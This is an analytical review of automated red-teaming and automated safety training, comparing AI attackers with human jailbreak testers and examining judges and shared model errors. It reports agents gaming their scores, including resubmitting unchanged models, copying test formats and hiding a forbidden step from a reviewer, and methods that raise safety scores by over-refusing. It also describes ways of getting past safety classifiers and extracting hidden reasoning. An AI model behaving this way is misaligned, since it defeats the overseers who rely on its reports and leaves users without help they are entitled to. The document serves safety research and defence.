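Anthropic ran bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. It tested Anvil on the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. Anvil's best jailbreak was more severe than the best human submission in 23 pairs and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours.

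The bounties took weeks or months, but the testers weren't working full time. In the bounty that lasted more than seven weeks, they put in a combined 430 hours, or about 61 hours a week. Ten full-time testers could have done the same work in just over a week. Much of the gap in calendar time therefore comes from letting people choose when and how much they work, but a bounty is still too slow for a developer that has to launch in two days.

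The score of 23 out of 24 also doesn't show how far ahead Anvil was. People apparently found nothing for four of the eight questions in that bounty, so almost any working jailbreak would have beaten them on those four.

Two other comparisons are more informative. For the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average, so its advantage didn't come only from making more attempts. Anthropic also compared the best two universal jailbreaks that people submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil found. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case. Five jailbreaks are a small sample, but universal ones matter most to a developer because a single one can expose a weakness that affects many questions.

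### Cyberattack tasks

The cybersecurity tests required the guarded model to carry out a whole attack, such as exploiting an old flaw in a web browser, rather than just give information. The attack took place in a simulated environment and had to avoid setting off the model's classifiers.

Anthropic asked outside experts to try six tasks on each of four model endpoints (the access points through which software reaches a model), which again made 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. When Anthropic checked the records, it found that in nine of those 11 the experts had used a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a success only if the guarded model carries out every step itself, so only two counted. Anvil succeeded in all 24, and its first success took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

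The strict rule makes sense for testing a safeguard, because a filter on one model can't stop code that another model wrote, but it is less suitable for measuring danger, since a criminal could also use a second model. Anvil had 24 successes, against the experts' 11 under the looser rule and 2 under the strict one. Anvil would have been ahead either way, but the strict count makes the experts look much worse than they would be as real attackers. Anvil also had help, from an unguarded Claude that planned its attacks.

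In an earlier cyber exercise described by 智东西, two expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Anvil may not have found one either, because it could have used a different approach for each of its 24 successes.

Automation alone doesn't explain Anvil's results. On a larger set of 124 cyber tasks, Anvil completed 118, while Anthropic's previous best automated system completed 75 with a similar budget. The older system could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, but it lacked tools for probing classifier scores and exploring complicated strategies. If Anthropic had compared the experts with the older system, the gap between people and machines would probably have been smaller.

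Anvil also kept trying for longer than most people would. In more than 84% of its cyber sessions, it made at least five attempts in a row to get a version of a request past the classifier. Tasks in the hardest set took about 2,800 messages each on average. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the safeguards raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times. They didn't stop Anvil, but they gave anyone monitoring the traffic far more suspicious messages to notice.

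### Leaks of hidden reasoning

Claude often reasons in hidden text before it answers, and Anthropic uses classifiers to stop users from extracting that text. The third contest tested these classifiers with tasks in maths, science and programming. Anthropic scored each leak for completeness and classed those that scored above a set threshold as substantial.

Anvil needed 435 requests for its first substantial leak. The human experts sent about 102,200 requests in a little over 27 hours, or about one a second. That is too fast to type, so they were almost certainly using programs to send requests in bulk. The comparison was therefore between people directing scripts and an AI that adapted its requests as it went.

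A race to the first success could also come down to luck. Suppose both sides had the same small chance of success with every request. The chance that the people would need at least $r$ times as many requests as Anvil is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

For $r=235$, that chance is about 0.4%. The true chance is higher, because requests sent in bulk are often similar, so they tend to fail together. But Anvil's later results also make luck an unlikely explanation. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 target tasks.

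Over the whole exercise, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil sent about 132,000 across 649 sessions. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe. Anthropic attributes Anvil's advantage here to efficiency and coverage, since Anvil reached similar leaks with far fewer requests and on more tasks.

### Do Anvil's results match real attacks?

An automated attacker could be very good at finding jailbreaks that nobody else would use. Anthropic has some evidence that this didn't happen with attempts to extract hidden reasoning. As it improved the classifiers, it compared Anvil's results with a replay of old attacks and with extraction attempts in real traffic.

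| Measure | Earlier classifiers | Later classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to produce a substantial leak, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Replayed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

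All the measures improved, so Anvil correctly identified which classifiers were weaker. Replaying old attacks greatly exaggerated the improvement. The share that got through fell by a factor of nearly 80, but an attacker that could adapt needed only about three times as many requests. On Opus 5, real extraction attempts still succeeded at nearly half the earlier rate.

Anthropic made other changes to its defences over the same period and acknowledges that the fall in real attacks can't all be attributed to Anvil. The attackers may also have changed. The fall is still better evidence than a score in a closed test, because Anthropic didn't choose what the attackers tried.

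For routine comparisons between classifiers, Anthropic also assembled a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranked the classifiers in the same order. The shorter test is useful for checking fixes, but it reveals little about strategies missing from the library.

### Who found which strategies?

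To see how the attacks differed, Anthropic sampled the human testers' and Anvil's attempts on the biological weapons classifiers. Claude summarised the method in each attempt and sorted the summaries into 54 groups.

| Who used the strategy | Groups | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

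People used more kinds of attack than Anvil (48 of the 54 strategies, compared with 36), but Anvil found more effective attacks.

Anvil's lead on the 30 shared strategies is fairly convincing. If each side had been equally likely to score higher on each strategy, Anvil would have led on 21 or more only about 2% of the time. This suggests Anvil was better at carrying out an attack once it had the idea, perhaps because it could revise its requests for longer.

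That also makes the human-only strategies harder to judge. Their low median could mean that the strategies are poor or that people carried them out less well than Anvil would have. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil those 18 strategies and scoring the results. If the scores rose sharply, that would mean people had found valuable ideas but lacked the time or skill to exploit them. Until then, the score of 0.38 doesn't show that a developer can safely ignore these strategies.

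The counts depend on the samples and on how finely Claude divided the strategies. A method that only people seem to have used might appear in Anvil's other sessions. Broader categories would probably merge some of the 18 groups with those that both sides used, while narrower ones might separate others.

### How fair were the contests?

Anvil may have had better information than the people it competed against. Its tools for probing classifier scores would let it see which failed requests came closest to working, which is much more useful than learning only that the classifier blocked them. If the bounty participants couldn't see the scores, some of Anvil's success came from access rather than skill. Anthropic has given government testers classifier scores and unprotected models, and this access helped them find more jailbreaks.

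A developer can fairly use this advantage, because it owns the classifiers and should use everything it knows about them to find flaws before outsiders do. The extra access is a problem only for the broader claim that AI is better than people at finding jailbreaks. To test that claim, Anthropic would have to give human testers and AI attackers the same tools.

The starting ideas may also have come from earlier human jailbreaks, in which case people deserve some of the credit for what Anvil did with them. Some of the 30 shared strategies might be shared only because researchers told Anvil about them. Anthropic could have learned from the bounty participants, since the last bounty ended on 11 September and the company declared its goal complete on 6 October. A run with no starting ideas would show how far Anvil can get alone.

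Measuring effort by requests or by hours unfairly favours Anvil. Counting requests leaves out the computing that each session uses to plan its next message, and comparing person-hours with Anvil's elapsed hours doesn't account for the many sessions that run during each hour.

Pay also affects how hard people try. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 in the public challenge of February 2025, after participants had held more than 300,000 chats. Two of them got through all eight questions with several separate jailbreaks. The prize money averages about $15 an hour over the 3,700 hours that Anthropic estimated for the challenge, and nearly everyone earned nothing. Those terms may suit curious people better than the best professionals. The 2026 bounties may have offered better terms, but any bounty shows only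 what people will do for its prize, and a determined criminal or a government could do much more.

The scoring may also favour Anvil. Claude sorted the strategies, and if a model also graded the severity of the jailbreaks, Anvil had thousands of chances to learn what scores well. People can exploit a grader too, as some did in Anthropic's first bounty, but an attacker that makes more attempts and adapts to each result has more chances to do it. Human experts could settle the matter by grading a sample of answers without knowing whether Anvil or a person had obtained them.

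Anthropic built the attacker, owned the defences, ran the bounties and judged the results. It had set itself the goal of reporting whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, and it decided that they were. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the October announcement came with no independent validation and covered a narrow set of challenges. In Anthropic's favour, it published the goal eight months before declaring it complete, and it used the same questions and classifiers for both sides. Exaggerating how easily its own safeguards fail would also have embarrassed the company, although it had a reason to promote its new tool.

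An outside team could repeat the test. Anthropic (2026) says in its current safety roadmap that it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. These evaluators could usefully choose new questions, hire their own attackers and give human and AI attackers the same feedback.

### Results from other contests

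OpenAI's AI attacker, GPT-Red, also outperformed human testers, breaking GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios compared with their 13%. Here too, the developer was testing its own attacker.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a set of hacking challenges. It reports a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones, apparently measured per run at a challenge, not per prompt. But "automated" here means that a program carried out the attack, and the program could be a simple script with no AI. The experts who sent a request every second in Anthropic's test would probably have counted as automated.

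The users also chose their own methods. People who can write a program to attack a model may already be more skilled or persistent, and they may write one only for challenges that suit it. Suppose skilled users succeed 70% of the time and others 45%, whichever method they use. If skilled users made nearly all the automated runs and the others made most of the manual ones, the results would look much like the study's, even though automation had made no difference. To measure the effect of automation, researchers would have to assign similar users to each method at random. The study supports only the claim that people who use programs tend to do better than people who don't.

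The evidence on outside attackers is mixed. UK AISI believes that its automated attack, published in February 2026, was the first of its kind to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people had fully broken only once in the public challenge. But Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that human attackers beat automated ones. These results needn't conflict, because automated attackers vary. Anthropic's two automated systems differed by 43 tasks out of 124, so whether people do better can depend on which system they are compared with.

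Whether or not AI attackers find more jailbreaks than human testers, developers still need human attacks to test defences trained on one model's attacks. The best large source is probably the public competitions run by Gray Swan, the security company behind the attacker model Shade, where people try to break leading models for prizes. These include the 2025 contest that OpenAI replicated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has analysed attacks from these competitions.

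Attacks from a competition are a better test when they are recent, so a new competition against GPT-5.6 would be more informative than its perfect score against the 2025 attacks. The 2025 competition also tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. To test for jailbreaks, developers still depend mostly on bounties like Anthropic's, where the company being tested chooses the questions and sets the prize.

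## Can AI systems design safety training as well as people can?

Once a jailbreak is found, fixing it requires deciding which examples to train on, what the model should have answered, and how to change the model without making it less useful. AI agents can now do much of this work when existing tests can measure the problem. In an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026, agents produced better training methods than experienced researchers proposed, but the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

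### AI labels and human labels

Labelling was the first part of safety training that models took over. Constitutional AI used AI labels for harm, but didn't show how much of its advantage came from those labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper, more directly compared RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses AI labels instead of human ones.

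Lee and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one on human labels and the other on labels from a much larger model. The larger model judged each pair of replies twice, swapping their order, because a reply's position can affect a model's judgement. Human raters then judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

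The AI labels agreed with the human ones on harmlessness only about 69% to 72% of the time, depending on the instructions, yet the model trained with AI labels was less harmful than the one trained with human labels. Noise in the human labels may explain this, since people often disagree about harm. But the raters only marked replies as harmless or harmful, so an evasive model could have scored well. The prompts also came from an existing set of conversations, so the result is weak evidence about new jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues warned that the labelling model could pass on its biases, and thought trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

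Developers later used the same approach to grade evaluations and score replies against written rubrics, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But labelling is only part of designing safety training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people still chose the data and the training method.

### A search through training methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 make most of those choices (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Earlier that year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on a different problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

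The August study gave the agents one kind of failure at a time, in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each search went like this:

1. Four agents read published research and wrote a shared survey of methods.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the latest scores, chose an idea and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Monitor models checked the agent's code against its paper and the rules. The agents could not train on test questions or copy answers from Claude or any larger model.
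4. The agent's program built the training data and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with all five agents, which then tried again.

A search ran for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. Most methods combined examples made from templates, public datasets and the small model's own replies.

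For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed. If the original model scored $s_0$ and the trained model scored $s$, the share closed was

$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on $n$ tests, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. This discouraged agents from neglecting a difficult test.

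| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
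| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injection

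The jailbreak figure of 67% comes from testing Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on requests disguised in three ways. The agents' top method also beat the original model on StrongREJECT, a held-out test with an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak. For prompt injection, the agents' top method for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved the model's score on InjecAgent, a held-out test that places attacks in the output of an agent's tools.

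Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model probes another in conversation and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the Qwen model's score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. A method from the middle of the rankings had already lowered it to 2.5, so moving from there to the top of the rankings made little difference in the audit.

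The agents needed several different tests to find methods that worked broadly. When one team worked with only one injection test, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% on a second test and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The same method still closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent. A narrow defence can therefore do well on InjecAgent, which makes the main study's held-out result for prompt injection less convincing.

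Searching with a single jailbreak test was no better. Three teams each worked on one test, and their best methods barely changed the scores, on average, on three tests they hadn't seen. Methods could also easily score well by refusing more. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

The evidence is weak for Anthropic's summary that the main study improved safety "without degrading capabilities". Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main searches, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The study's check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Each drop could be due to chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about 0.1% of the time. The true chance is somewhat higher because some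 searches used the same model. For prompt injection, the drop may explain part of the safety gain, since a model that follows fewer instructions will probably follow fewer planted ones.

### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. They could use AI to find papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then turned each proposal into a working method and tested it on the same small models.

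The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best of seven human ideas closed 10%. For prompt injection, the agents closed 79%, while none of the three human ideas closed more than 15%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because people submitted each idea without seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. The study's researchers may not be the strongest in the field, since staff at leading AI companies may have more time and resources.

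In the jailbreak search, the agents' advantage came from testing and revising their methods, which the researchers weren't allowed to do. In the first 14.5 hours, none of the five agents' accepted methods beat the best human idea. That idea would have won if each agent had submitted only its first method.

The agents gained that advantage cheaply. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents cost $290 for the 14.5 hours they needed to beat the best human jailbreak idea, and $960 for a full 48-hour search. One human idea cost up to $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the graphics processors and of the staff who built the system and chose the tests. A human researcher who could run experiments would cost more, but might need far fewer attempts.

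Chen and colleagues also started 30 new searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. The agents still depended on human research, because they could all read the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Another human idea may add little once agents can read thousands of pages of earlier ideas and test variations quickly.

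### Larger models

The agents' methods also worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The largest of these had only 14 billion parameters, so the team ran separate searches on models with 32 and 72 billion. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week and tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful or misleading behaviour at once. Each agent had eight graphics processors, for a total of about 16,000 processor-hours per model. At this size, the $4 an hour for running an agent is no longer a useful guide to the total cost.

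Over-refusal limited what the agents could achieve. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed the over-refusal check. The highest-scoring rejected version closed 43.2% of the gap for giving harmful help, while the best accepted version closed 9.4%. The agents could make the model much safer by this measure only by making it refuse more legitimate requests.

Another trial was closer to how a company might use such agents. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of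 ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was searching for a high score on the same audit used to judge it, and 65% was the best of its attempts. Anthropic's full training presumably has to deal with many more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a released model would need.

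### Agents that broke the rules

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores by cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each case. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In 10 cases, agents built training data that copied a test's format, and in 8 they hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged attempt, a resubmission, reached the top three in its search, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

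The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Future models may not reveal their plans, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Two smaller experiments

Chen and colleagues' agents needed a collection of tests before they could start, whereas the Anthropic system described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts from a single example of bad behaviour, which could come from an automated audit. An agent guesses why the example worked, then generates related questions by changing one or two features at a time. For each idea, it writes 20 harmful questions and 20 harmless ones. Another agent trains the model on different mixtures of these questions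 and ordinary data.

A3 holds out about a tenth of its ideas, chosen for being unusual, as a test. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced failures on sycophancy, political neutrality and jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks. A method that generated all its questions in advance did worse on these jailbreaks, failing on 12.7% of the held-out questions, well above the 5% target.

However, A3 wrote its own held-out questions, and the trained model was sycophantic on 5.3% of them. On a published sycophancy test, which may be harder, the failure rate fell only from 68.0% to 42.0%. Zhang and colleagues report no outside test for jailbreaks. A3 also did less well on a Llama model. The agent had to use ordinary data for 85% of the training to protect the model's general abilities, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over 2 percentage points.

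In November 2026, two writers on the forum LessWrong tried a similar idea with one graphics processor (Skye and Eam, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*). They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to fix a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Over 12 hours, GPT wrote training conversations and tested the results on 338 questions. In one harmless example, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The model declines and offers to help write an honest update.

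Skye and Eam kept another 337 questions until GPT had chosen its final version. A smaller GPT model graded each reply three times.

| Held-out result | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | After GPT's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to give harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Judged to refuse a harmless request | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

GPT's version gave less harmful help than the official model but refused about three times as many harmless requests. This broke the experiment's rule that refusals could rise by at most five percentage points from the starting model. GPT may have made the model stricter without making it better. The held-out questions came from the same two public collections as the others, and Skye and Eam report no separate test with new jailbreaks. GPT also wrote the examples itself, so the small model could learn by copying a much stronger one, which Chen and colleagues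 had forbidden.

### What people still supply

In all three projects, agents designed much of the training, but people decided what it should achieve.

| Job | Automated researchers | A3 | LessWrong experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | People chose the ten failures, with three to five tests and a held-out test for each | People chose three failures and some published tests; A3 wrote the rest | People chose two public sets of questions |
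| Defining harm | A definition of each failure, plus the tests' scoring rules | A description of the right behaviour, which a model used to grade replies | A five-part score |
| Limiting cheating | Rules, hidden test data and monitor models | A fixed process, with held-out questions | Held-out questions and limits on refusals and harmful help |
| Final audit | Petri, with a separate scoring scale for each failure | Published tests for sycophancy and political neutrality only | The held-out questions, graded by a model |

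Some of this work grows with the number of risks. Before accepting a test, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 replies by hand. Assuming three minutes per item, that would take 2.5 hours per test. A failure with four to six tests would then take 10 to 15 hours, and 100 failures would take 1,000 to 1,500 hours. That is manageable for a large company and less time than people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers. But the estimate doesn't include the time needed to notice a new or rare failure and build suitable tests for it, which could be much longer.

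Tests also need replacing as models improve. Chen and colleagues used a test only if the original model scored below 90% on it, because a higher score left little to improve. So a developer would have to repeat some of the work for each new generation of models.

The work of checking whether one fix causes another problem could grow even faster, because ten failures make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. But a joint audit can look for all the failures in the same conversations. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, only two of 340 scored versions made any of the ten measured behaviours significantly worse, so these conflicts may be less common than the number of pairs suggests.

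Developers could also automate more of the testing. A3 already produces a set of questions from a single example, and Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. This would save a lot of human work, but people would still need to check that the test measures the right thing.

Defining harm may take less work for jailbreaks than for other failures, because the written rules that developers already use to train classifiers can cover many styles of attack. People have to write a new rule only when the kind of harm is new. For example, a new jailbreak that seeks forbidden chemistry needs a new test, but the rule about chemistry can stay the same.

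## What blind spots pass from the generating model to the defence?

If the attacker model never produces some class of attack, a defender trained only on its attacks won't be trained to resist that class, and a test written by the same model won't reveal the problem. The defender may resist the missing class anyway, because training on one kind of attack sometimes helps with others. But developers can't rely on this, since the self-play experiments showed much smaller gains on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones.

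### Why more attempts don't close every gap

Suppose attacks fall into classes, and each try has a chance $p_k$ of producing a working attack of class $k$. The chance of missing that class on all of $n$ independent tries is $(1-p_k)^n$, so the number of classes an attacker can expect to find is

$$\sum_k\left[1-(1-p_k)^n\right].$$

When $p_k=0$, class $k$ adds nothing to the sum, however large $n$ is. The table shows an invented case with three classes, in which a model makes 10,000 tries and human testers make 500.

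| Class | Model's chance per try | Model finds it | Humans' chance per try | Humans find it | Either finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 100% | 0.001 | 39% | 100% |
| B | 0.0001 | 63% | 0.001 | 39% | 78% |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 39% | 39% |
| Expected number of classes | | 1.6 | | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The model finds more than the humans do, but it makes 20 times as many tries. Running it for longer would help only with class B, so even unlimited tries would add less than 0.4 to its expected total. The 500 human tries add more than 0.5, mostly because the humans might find class C.

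The formula simplifies how real attackers behave. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a true zero is rare, but a one-in-a-trillion chance is no more useful than zero. Tries also aren't independent. An attacker that learns from each reply can raise its chances as it goes, while one that repeats a trick, as attackers in self-play tend to, gains less from each extra try than the formula predicts.

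### Five ways for a gap to pass on

An attack reaches the training data only if the attacker model produces the idea and writes it out without refusing, and the judge then recognises that it worked. The chance $p_k$ is therefore the product of three chances. If the model produces the idea on 1% of tries, writes it out half the time, and the judge recognises a fifth of the successes, then $p_k=0.01\times0.5\times0.2=0.001$. If any of the three chances is zero, the attack never reaches the training data.

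A gap can also affect many classes at once when models from one family share an error or people left something out of the rules. The table uses the earlier example of a chatbot that mustn't insult people.

| Source of the gap | Example | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker never comes up with the attack | It never tries asking for a comedy sketch | Partly, by comparing its attacks with people's |
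| The attacker's safety training makes it refuse | It declines to write requests for insults | Yes |
| The judge misses harm or invents it | It passes a sarcastic compliment, or objects to a friendly joke | Yes |
| Attacker, defender and judge share an error | None of them recognises an insult in regional slang | Yes on exam questions, hardly at all on jailbreaks |
| People left a gap in the rules | The rules cover insults about looks but not about accents | Not directly |

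### Attacks that the model doesn't write

The best evidence on missing ideas comes from Anvil, whose sampled attempts lacked 18 groups of strategies that human testers had used. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped build another automated attacker at the security firm Dreadnode, told Help Net Security that he thinks skilled people are still ahead in areas including long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new targets with "limited prior attack history". He hadn't formally compared his system with experts, but his point about new targets is plausible because a model learns about attacks largely from what people have written about them.

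The attacking model's refusals to write attacks are easier to measure. In the test that 智东西 describes, safeguards on the attacking model blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, though they may block requests that the model itself would not refuse. In one self-play experiment, a small Llama model refused to write the attack about a quarter of the time.

Models refuse to write attacks on some subjects more than others. Dheekonda said that highly aligned models decline to build tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. The model therefore writes the fewest attacks on some of the subjects where a defence most needs them, and extra tries on other subjects won't help. If refusals fell evenly on every class, they would only reduce the number of tries. In the invented case, blocking 97% of 10,000 tries would leave 300, and the model would find about 1.0 classes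 on average instead of 1.6. The developer could then make up the difference by running the model for longer.

### Judges that miss harm or invent it

If a judge misses real harm, the attacker gets no reward for an attack that worked and soon stops using it, so the defender never learns to resist it. If the judge labels harmless replies as harmful, those replies enter the training data with the wrong label and teach the defender to over-refuse.

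A study of automated attacks on Claude models shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Its original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), appeared in June and covered 7,826 harmful requests. A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and three other models then judged each one. By majority vote, they confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5.

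For a later version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) replaced the panel of three judges with five judges from five companies and required four of them to agree. The totals fell to 1,315 and 620, a drop of 19% for one model and 12% for the other. One of the original judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it reviewed, so in practice the majority rule required only one of the other two to agree.

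The newer version also covered Fable 5.1. The table shows how the share of attack attempts that succeeded depends on the number of votes required. It covers only the attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
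| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule, but Opus 4.8 is the weakest under the two loosest rules and Fable 5.1 under the others. The rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold across the rules, although the replies are the same.

Much of this spread comes from one judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash classed 20.0% of the flagged replies as harmful, while the other four judges classed between 58.3% and 66.5% as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro had the highest rate, so it and Gemini could have agreed on at most 53.5% of replies. Franco reports that Gemini agreed with the other judges on 53% to 59%, so GPT-6 Astra Pro must have classed as harmful almost every reply that Gemini did. These two judges mostly disagreed about how bad a reply has to be before it counts as harmful.

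These votes don't establish which judge drew the line correctly, because people checked only small samples of the replies. In a sample of Fable 5.1 replies on which all five judges agreed, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a caution or an educational framing. Franco found that most of these still gave the attacker what they wanted, so the panel was right to count those. A judge that read only the opening of each reply would have missed them.

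The panel saw only the replies that the fast scorer had flagged, so it could correct false alarms but not missed harms. The share of flagged replies it confirmed varied greatly between sets of attacks. On Opus 4.8, with the same scorer, it confirmed about 55% for two attack methods and 15.5% for a third. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's error rate on one kind of attack and assume it holds for the rest.

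The highest share, 93.8%, came from the only set in which the attacker model scored its own attempts. A scorer that flags only the most obvious successes would also get a high share, so somebody would have to read a sample of the replies it didn't flag to find out whether it missed less obvious ones.

### Errors that models share

Using a second model as judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

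Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would probably pick them too. Comparing pairs of models is more useful. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different base architectures, gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added nearly 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added nearly 8. Switching to an unrelated model would therefore remove only about a third of the agreement above chance. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

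Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what such similarity does to judging and training. Their measure of similarity builds on a simple formula:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

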